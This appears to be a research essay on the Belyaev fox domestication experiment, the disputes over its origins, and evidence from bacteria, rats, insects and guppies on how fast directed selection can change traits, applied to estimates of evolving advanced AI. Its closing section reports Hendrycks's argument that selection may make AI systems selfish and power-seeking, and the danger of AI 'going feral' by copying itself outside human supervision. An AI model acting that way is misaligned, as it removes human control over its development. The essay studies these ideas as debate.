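Fur traders in the nineteenth century had repeatedly failed to breed foxes in captivity. The animals escaped or refused to mate, and females often ate their young. Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton succeeded on Prince Edward Island by giving foxes large enclosures with hollow logs for dens, and opened a farm in 1887 with two breeding pairs. By 1913 a single pair sold for 30,000 Canadian dollars. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur industry, supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. A photograph from 1922 shows him holding one of his farm foxes.

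When Belyaev began, his foxes' ancestors had been breeding on farms for about 70 years. Lord and colleagues found no record of Canadian farmers deliberately selecting for friendliness. However, foxes too frightened to breed in captivity left no descendants on the farms, and experts at the time believed docile foxes had more young. Belyaev then favoured exceptionally calm foxes when he picked his founders.

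Later genetic work supports this history. In *Missing history of a modern domesticate*, Rando, Alexander and colleagues (2024) examined DNA that foxes inherit only from their mothers in 369 foxes from ten farm populations. Every maternal line was North American, and most were consistent with an origin in eastern Canada. Trut co-wrote the paper, so little dispute remains about where the foxes came from.

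### Did selection for tameness cause the other traits?

The Canadian foxes sometimes had white patches and floppy ears, and farmers on Prince Edward Island had deliberately bred for white markings. Lord and colleagues argue that the Siberian experiment therefore can't show that selection for tameness produced these traits. In 2023 Lord told Salon that all the accompanying traits had existed on Prince Edward Island decades earlier. That claim goes further than her paper, which found no earlier record of curled tails or early maturity.

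The earlier history weakens Belyaev's case without refuting it. A trait can exist before an experiment and still become more common because of it, and white patches were 12 times as common in the tame foxes as in the unselected ones. Trut had already argued in 1999 that inbreeding was too low to explain the new traits, since a pup had only a 2–7% chance of inheriting both copies of a gene from the same ancestor. Some of the genes were also dominant, so the founders could not have carried them without showing the trait.

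Lord and colleagues favor genetic drift, in which a gene becomes more or less common by chance, as the explanation for the difference. Drift is strongest when a population descends from few animals. A small group of foxes had founded a new population at least three times: when the Canadian farms started, when Frank shipped foxes to Russia, and when Belyaev chose his founders. Trut's low inbreeding figures suggest that drift during the experiment was modest, but they don't cover the earlier events.

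The experiment's design makes it hard to rule out chance. It involved thousands of foxes but only one line bred for tameness, and that line could have come to differ from the unselected line for reasons unrelated to behaviour. If several separate lines had all developed white patches when bred for tameness, chance would be a poor explanation.

Crossing tame animals with fearful ones is another way to test whether the same genes cause tameness and white patches. If they do, descendants that inherit one trait should tend to inherit the other. Researchers who made such crosses with rats bred for tameness found no such connection. The genetic studies of foxes that Lord and colleagues reviewed hadn't addressed the question. Comparing individuals within the tame line is less useful, because nearly all of those foxes are now tame.

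Some traits may result from calm behaviour. Foxes raise their tails when excited, so a friendly fox may hold its tail up more often even if the tail itself has not changed. Stress also suppresses breeding in captivity, so lower stress could explain the tame foxes' longer breeding season. Belyaev and Trut reported early on that foxes which became more fearful with age stopped breeding early in the year.

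The clearest evidence against Belyaev's theory comes from skulls. Trut had reported that the tame foxes had shorter, wider snouts than farm foxes. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021) compared 30 skulls from the tame line, 23 from unselected farm foxes and 20 from wild foxes, nearly all trapped in eastern Canada. The skulls of the two farmed groups were almost the same shape. Both groups differed from the wild foxes roughly three times as much as from each other, and had about 7% less room for the brain relative to skull size than the wild foxes did.

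These changes therefore seem to have arisen mostly on fur farms, before anyone selected strictly for tameness. Kistner and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was chance, life in captivity or mild, unintended selection for docility. If it was selection for docility, Belyaev's theory could still be partly right, but it would be odd for decades of much stronger selection to add so little.

### The replies to the critics

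Trut and two colleagues objected to the critique in a 2020 letter to the journal. They titled it *Belyaev's and PEI's Foxes: A Far Cry*, rejecting the comparison between the Siberian foxes and those of Prince Edward Island. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder also wrote a letter, *Straw Foxes* (2020), whose title suggests that the critics had attacked a straw man. In *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* (2020), Lord, Larson and Karlsson called the syndrome an attractive hypothesis that needs evidence.

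Wright and colleagues (2020) conceded more in a third response, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*. They accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins and agreed that there was little evidence that pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, caused the syndrome. But they thought Lord and colleagues' criteria were so strict that they excluded features nearly all domesticated animals share. Wright and colleagues defended a smaller syndrome of changes in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour.

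Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answered that even the evidence about brains relied on poor comparisons. One study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which are descendants of domestic horses that returned to the wild. Another compared sheep with a wild species whose ancestors split from those of sheep more than a million years ago. Lord and colleagues accept only increased tameness as a trait that all domesticated animals share, partly because people define domestication by it.

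The two sides are partly answering different questions. Wright and colleagues ask whether domesticated animals tend to resemble one another, a question that requires comparing many species. Belyaev's theory was meant to explain the resemblance, and Wright and colleagues offer the fox experiment little support on that point. Other biologists accept the resemblance but explain it differently. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) attributes it to changes in how domesticated animals reproduce.

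Biologists still don't agree on what domestication is. *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'* (Spengler and Oliveira, 2025) answers criticism of two recent attempts at a common definition, one of them by Lord and colleagues. Whether Belyaev domesticated foxes or Canadian farmers had already done so depends partly on the definition.

### Where the tameness came from

According to ScienceAlert, the critics accept the main result, that Belyaev bred tamer foxes, and Lord and colleagues recommend the population for studying the genetics of behaviour. But the critics dispute the popular explanation of how the foxes became tamer so fast.

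They argue that some farm foxes were already friendly, and that selection acted on this standing variation to make the behaviour much more common. Researchers who study the genetics of the tame and aggressive lines had reached the same view. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* describes the rapid change in the first ten generations as strong evidence that the founders already carried the relevant genetic differences.

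Experiments with other animals fit this explanation. Breeders who started with nervous dogs changed the dogs' behaviour further in three generations. Belyaev's team also bred rats that had lived close to people, and saw significant changes within 13 generations. Wild river otters were much harder to breed. Trut reports that only 8 of 50 captured otters contributed to the next generation, and the team eventually abandoned the attempt.

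Canadian farmers had already got the foxes past that stage. Counting from the farm that opened in 1887, going from newly captive foxes to the first elite ones took nearly 80 years, rather than six.

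## What domestication shows about the speed of evolution

Even if taming the foxes took eighty years instead of six, that is extremely fast for evolution. An optimist can accept the critics' account of the Canadian farms and still argue as follows:

1. Breeders changed foxes within decades, when comparable changes in nature take thousands of years.
2. They did it by choosing the parents, so directed selection is far faster than undirected evolution.
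3. Programmers can direct artificial evolution too.
4. Artificial evolution could therefore produce advanced AI quickly.

Trut came close to stating the first premise when she wrote that her team had "compressed into a few decades an ancient process" that originally took thousands of years.

The foxes support the argument even if they did not become more intelligent, because they show that selection can quickly change inherited behaviour, which depends on the brain. A programmer also has advantages over any breeder, because a computer can finish a generation in seconds, test millions of candidates and keep only the best few.

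The fox experiment was also tiny by the standards of evolution. It had used 45,000 foxes by 1999. Suppose each lived for a year with a brain that performed 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Cotra's figure for a human and surely too high for a fox. Their brains would have performed about 10^27 FLOP altogether, which a one-gigawatt data centre could do in less than two weeks.

Trut's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of directing selection, though, because the ancient process she had in mind was dog domestication, and she thinks people may have deliberately bred wolves during part of it. A fairer test would compare the foxes with a species that nobody bred, using a unit that works for both.

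### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of one generation of selection with a simple formula:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's average. The response is how far the next generation's average moves. It equals the selection differential times heritability, the share of the variation that selection can use. If a herd averages 50 on some score, the chosen parents average 60 and heritability is 0.35, the offspring should average 53.5. The rest of the parents' advantage came from luck, upbringing and other things they don't pass on.

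To compare different traits, biologists measure the response in standard deviations. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of individuals fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The top 5% average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20% average 1.40.

These are roughly the shares of male and female foxes that Trut's team allowed to breed. Each parent contributes half the genes, so the selection differential was about 1.7 standard deviations. Trut's team had estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in defensive behaviour. If that figure also holds for tameness, the foxes should have become tamer by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. Selection was about as strong at the beginning. According to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*, Trut started the larger breeding programme with the calmest 10% of the farm's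 foxes and a dozen from a preliminary project.

The equation also shows that breeding will fail if the animals don't differ genetically in a trait. The trait's heritability is then zero, and so is the response, however strictly the breeder selects. Trut reports that foxes have little or no genetic variation in how often they breed, and fur farmers' attempts to get more than one litter a year all failed.

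### How fast the foxes changed

The published results give the share of elite pups, not an average tameness score. We can estimate the average from the share by assuming that tameness follows a bell curve with a constant spread, and that a pup counts as elite if its tameness is above a fixed threshold. The average pup is then 0.92 standard deviations below the threshold if 18% of pups are elite, and 0.39 below if 35% are.

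Undark gives figures for two earlier generations, which makes it possible to follow the change from the first elite pups onwards:

| Generation | Elite pups | Average pup, relative to the threshold | Change per generation since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 2.05 below | |
| 7 | 10% | 1.28 below | 0.77 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.92 below | 0.12 |
| 20 | 35% | 0.39 below | 0.05 |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% | 0.52 to 0.84 above | 0.06 to 0.12 |

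The foxes' jump between the sixth and seventh generations is about what the breeder's equation predicts, although a few pups more or less would change it a lot. After that, the foxes changed much more slowly than predicted. Between generations 10 and 20 they moved by about half a standard deviation, while the equation predicts six.

There are several possible reasons. The 35% heritability estimate came from tests of defensive behaviour in ordinary farm foxes, and heritability may have been lower for friendliness in the tame line. The team also mated some tame foxes with foxes from commercial farms, which lowered the average tameness. And once many pups were rated elite, the team could no longer use the test to identify the tamest. The same problem would affect any search in which many candidates can reach the top score.

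### Foxes and human ancestors

The growth of the human brain is the most relevant example of undirected evolution. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the cranial capacity of our ancestors at about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago, compared with 1,350 to 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals. This is a threefold increase in roughly 100,000 generations.

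Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, fitted a trend in brain size to 233 fossil skulls. Among living people, one standard deviation in brain size is about 10%. The trend rises by about 13 of these standard deviations in 127,600 generations, or 0.0001 per generation. Between generations 10 and 20, the foxes changed about 500 times as fast, in standard deviations per generation. If a breeder could sustain that rate, a change of 13 standard deviations would take about 250 generations.

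This ratio depends on several assumptions besides the bell curve. The first is that a standard deviation of tameness is equivalent to a standard deviation of brain size, although one may be much harder to change than the other. The ratio also compares ten generations of foxes with an average over three million years, and Gingerich finds that brain size hardly changed between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, or between 1.5 and 0.7 million. If nearly all the growth took place in the remaining 1.2 million years, the brain was growing almost three times as fast as the average, and the ratio falls below 200. Other researchers doubt that growth came in bursts. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* describes a gradual increase within each species that was faster in more recent species.

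The length of the interval matters even more than the pauses. Natural populations change back and forth, so the net change per generation is smaller over a longer period. When Gingerich compared every pair of dates in the fossil record, the closer pairs gave much higher rates. From these rates he inferred a change of 0.15 standard deviations in a typical single generation, which is also the median in field studies of living species. Over ten generations, his trend implies about 0.03 per generation. The foxes changed by 0.05 per generation, less than twice as fast.

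The figure of 0.15 is probably too high for brain size, because two skulls can differ even if the population hasn't changed. When Gingerich averaged the skulls over periods of 100,000 years and smoothed the result, the estimate fell to 0.003. The foxes could therefore have evolved anywhere from about two to several hundred times as fast as brain size did, with the largest ratio coming from the comparison with the long-term trend.

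The field studies suggest that this advantage came from consistent selection. Wild populations often change as quickly as the foxes did, but they don't keep changing in the same direction, whereas Trut's team selected for the same thing every year for decades. This supports the second premise, at least for traits that already vary. A programmer can select for intelligence just as consistently, whereas natural selection often favoured smaller brains because large ones use a lot of energy. But the foxes changed through new combinations of genetic differences they already had, and consistent selection doesn't help if the useful difference doesn't exist yet.

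### Bacteria with a new source of food

An experiment with bacteria shows how long a population may take to evolve a new trait. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who also worked on the digital organisms in Avida, started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from the same strain. His laboratory has moved them to fresh liquid every day since. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and much more citrate, which they can't use when oxygen is present because they don't take it into the cell.

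For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations grew on citrate. Each had tested billions of mutations by then, according to the original report, quoted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*. By generation 31,500, one population contained bacteria that could use citrate, but only very weakly. By about generation 33,000, after 15 years, their descendants had improved enough to take over the population, which grew to several times its earlier size.

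Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, worked out what had happened. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put one copy of the gene next to a promoter, a kind of genetic switch, that stays on in oxygen. Further copies of the rearranged stretch then made the bacteria much better at using citrate.

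The laboratory never saw the decisive mutation in the original strain, which put its rate there below 4 in 10 trillion per cell per generation. Lenski's group also restarted evolution from 270 frozen samples of the successful population and got 17 new citrate users, all from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two earlier mutations had made the final one possible or useful.

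Even with an enormous population, the species took 31,500 generations to turn on a gene it already had, and eleven of the twelve populations did not turn it on at all. This evidence suggests that new abilities evolve far more slowly than existing ones change.

A later experiment complicates this conclusion. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, either gave bacteria citrate as their only food, or gave them a little other food as well and moved them to fresh liquid weekly instead of daily. Bacteria that couldn't use citrate soon stopped growing, so even a slight ability to use it was a great advantage. The team obtained 46 independent citrate users. The first mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations, and strong growth on citrate evolved within 100. Several of the 46 came from Lenski's strain, after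 nine weeks of weekly transfers.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues conclude that the long delay was an artefact of Lenski's conditions. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, add that Lenski's strain has a broken gene that keeps it from recovering a nutrient it loses when it takes in citrate. They think a different strain would probably have evolved to use citrate quickly in all twelve flasks. But Blount and colleagues sequenced two citrate users from generation 33,000, and the one without the mutation that gets around this defect grew better on citrate than the one with it. The defect therefore can't explain the whole delay.

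Lenski's side considers the direct-selection results irrelevant to what happened in the original flasks. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* attributes the delay partly to an earlier change in the bacteria's metabolism. They had adapted to feeding on acetate, which other cells released. This made access to citrate slightly useful, whereas before it had been harmful. Mutations with larger benefits had also become rare by then, so the first weak citrate users had less competition.

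The disagreement about the original flasks matters little for the speed of evolution. A well-chosen selection regime reduced the number of generations needed for strong growth on citrate by a factor of about 300, and for the first signs of growth by a factor of over 2,000. This is better evidence for the optimist than anything in the fox experiment, because the bacteria needed new mutations. The number of trials was still large, since each flask in the first version of the experiment started with about three billion cells.

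In the same experiment, Van Hofwegen and colleagues also tested a strain with the citrate gene deleted, and it never evolved the ability to use citrate. Strict selection worked within weeks when the bacteria only had to turn on a gene they already had, but it failed when they had to evolve another way of taking in citrate. A search for intelligence that starts with simple nervous systems would have to evolve many of the parts it needs, and nobody knows how many of them would be as hard to evolve as a replacement for the missing gene.

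### How far existing variation can go

Selection on existing differences can produce organisms that surpass the best in the original population, as well as making the best more common. In a maize experiment that began in Illinois in 1896, breeders selected for oil in the kernels for about a hundred generations. Oil content rose from about 5% to about 20%, far higher than in any of the original plants.

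This is possible when many genes each have a small effect. In MacKay's model, a 10,000-bit string with only good bits is 100 standard deviations above the average of random strings, so no random population would contain one. But all its bits are already present in different members of the population, so selection and recombination can put it together without new mutations. In maize, new mutations probably contributed too over such a long period.

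Trut reports that even the least tame foxes in her line were tamer than the calmest ordinary farm foxes. If she is right, the foxes also moved beyond their starting range of tameness. An optimist can reasonably answer the critics that existing variation may hold a great deal of unused potential.

But the maize plants already made oil, and selection increased the amount. Each bit in MacKay's model likewise contributes to fitness independently. A brain that can reason about mathematics may differ from a fox's brain in how its parts work together, and if the parts are useless separately, recombination won't assemble them. It is hard to judge from foxes whether intelligence is more like oil content or the missing citrate gene. Experiments that selected for learning or brain size are more relevant.

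### Breeding for learning

In the 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats according to how many errors they made in a maze. Within about seven generations, nearly all the "maze-bright" rats made fewer errors than the "maze-dull" ones. Later tests by Lloyd Searle found that the bright rats were hungrier for the reward and less easily distracted, and that the dull rats were afraid of parts of the apparatus. The bright rats weren't better at everything, so their rapid improvement in the maze may not have been the result of selection for intelligence.

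In 1958 Cooper and Zubek raised maze-bright and maze-dull rats of another strain in different surroundings. The bright rats did much better in mazes when both kinds grew up in ordinary laboratory cages. But the dull rats nearly caught up when both were raised in cages full of ramps, tunnels and other objects, and the bright rats did as badly as the dull ones when both were raised in bare cages. The breeders had produced an inherited difference that was large in the surroundings where they tested for it and almost disappeared in others.

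Researchers have also bred insects for learning ability. In *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection*, researchers let parasitic wasps lay eggs on a yellow or a blue background. A day later, they offered the wasps both colours and bred only from those that chose the colour they had been trained on. Learning improved significantly in all four selected lines within ten generations, while four lines with randomly chosen parents showed no consistent change.

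Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies that remembered which of two foods had tasted bitter and avoided laying eggs on it. *Transgenerational loss and recovery of early learning ability in foraging predatory mites* mentions their high-learning and low-learning lines, which came from the same original population. Selection could act on inherited differences in learning ability, which exist in natural populations of fruit flies. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015) confirmed these differences by crossing twelve inbred lines in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*.

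Selective breeding doesn't always change the intended trait. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* describes an attempt to breed flies that were better at learning smells in a Y-shaped maze. Their learning and memory stayed the same, but their climbing changed. Breeding Tryon's rats for maze performance led to a similar problem. Maze performance depends on fear, hunger and movement as well as learning, and selection may act on whichever of these varies most.

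These experiments show that learning can respond to selection within about ten generations. But rats could already learn mazes, and wasps and flies could already associate a colour or a taste with a result. Selection made them better at these tasks, or more willing to do them. It did not give any of them a kind of thinking that their species had lacked.

### Breeding for larger brains

In the closest experiment to a directed version of human evolution, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies, a small tropical fish, directly for brain size. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair breed first. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* describes how they then weighed both parents' brains, corrected for body length, and bred from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains. They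 started with three groups of 75 pairs and bred one large-brained and one small-brained line from each group.

The lines separated quickly:

| Generation | Difference in relative brain size |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 13.6% |
| 5 | 15.4% |

*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* gives the first figure and attributes the response to standing variation because it was so fast and so similar in all three groups. The second figure comes from *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*, and the third from *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, which also reports that the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons.

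If half of the difference came from the large-brained lines, their brains grew by about 1.4% per generation. At that rate, a guppy's brain would triple in about 77 generations, while the human brain took roughly 100,000 generations to triple. This comparison is very favorable to the optimistic case for evolutionary search.

But the extrapolation assumes that the response continues for fifteen times as long as the experiment lasted, and the drawbacks of larger brains may prevent that. In their first report on these fish, in 2013, Kotrschal and colleagues found that the large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring. A breeder can protect animals from many such drawbacks by feeding them and keeping predators away, as long as they still produce enough young. A programmer can avoid the drawbacks completely by not penalizing candidates for the size of their networks, but then has to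 pay for the computation.

Larger brains brought some mental advantages. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reports that females from the large-brained lines did better in a learning task and that males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. The biologists Healy and Rowe questioned whether the females' result showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). In a later test, females had to relearn which choice earned a reward each time the experimenters reversed it, and brain size did not predict how they approached the task.

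The gains seem real but narrow. A guppy with a brain three times as large might still do little more than learn mazes quickly. Human ancestors' brains tripled in size while they also evolved language, long childhoods and culture, and selection for size alone wouldn't necessarily produce any of those. The guppies show that selection can easily increase brain size, but AI developers don't need selection for that, because they can already make a network larger by changing a number in a program.

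### What the saving is worth

If directing selection reduced the number of generations by a factor of 1,000, it would solve most of the problem of elapsed time. That factor is higher than the fox experiment supports but within the range of the citrate experiments. If our ancestors since the first neurons averaged one generation a year, the search would need 600,000 generations instead of 600 million, which would take about a week at one second per generation.

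Even a thousandfold reduction would leave the computation out of reach. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about two trillion years to perform the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor, and the reduction would shorten that to about two billion years.

The breeding experiments don't suggest a way to remove the other nine. Breeders choose parents but leave mutations to chance, so their results can't be used to estimate how much informed variation could save. Selection for a trait that already varies also provides little evidence about the steps that took longest in nature, which may have been slow because the right mutation hadn't occurred.

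The small amount of computation in the fox experiment doesn't remove this difficulty. The foxes' brains performed at most 10^27 FLOP during the experiment, fourteen orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. But Belyaev began with animals that could already see, remember, recognise individuals and learn whom to trust. Most of the reduction in computation came from this starting point, and only a small part from his choice of parents. A programmer starting with random networks would have to find a working equivalent of a fox's brain before they could run a similar experiment with so little computation.

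### What in AI resembles the foxes

The closest equivalent to fox domestication in AI is selection among variants of an already capable model, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments on pretrained language models. Gradient training on human writing had already given those models their abilities, as hundreds of millions of years of evolution had given the foxes theirs. The speed of such experiments is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly selection can adjust an existing AI, but a poor one to how quickly it could make one.

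The genetic differences among the foxes had survived many generations of natural selection, so most combinations of them still produced a healthy fox. Random changes to a model's weights are new, untested mutations, and they have to be tiny to avoid ruining the model. But a computer can score a variant in seconds, while Trut's team had to watch each pup for half a year.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with domestication for a different purpose. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they ask whether competition will make AI systems selfish and power-seeking. They are responding to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that it will. He reasoned that AI systems vary, pass on their features and succeed to different degrees, and that natural selection requires nothing more.

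Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems meet these conditions, but point out that domesticated animals do too. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by not breeding aggressive ones. The results of selection depend on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. Boudry and Friederich don't think domestication guarantees safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight and an army could do the same with AI. They would also expect real danger if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

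Their argument concerns the motives of AI systems, not how quickly anyone could evolve them, but it uses the distinction between choosing the changes and choosing which variants survive. They consider choosing the survivors more important. That makes sense for motives, because a breeder who rejects every aggressive dog will get gentle ones even if all the mutations are random. For speed, choosing the changes is probably more important, because someone who knows what to change doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation to occur, as a breeder does.

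Boudry and Friederich also note that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing what genes were, and that engineers who train neural networks they don't understand are partly returning to that way of working. This slightly supports the optimistic view, since it means a programmer could select for intelligence without having a theory of it. But breeders could succeed without knowing about genes because they started with working animals that had already evolved.

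They mention speed only once, when describing Hendrycks's view that natural selection might produce complex adaptations in digital systems "in the blink of an eye" because these systems can copy themselves far faster than any organism. Faster copying may shorten each generation, but it doesn't determine how many generations a complex adaptation needs or how much computation each would use.
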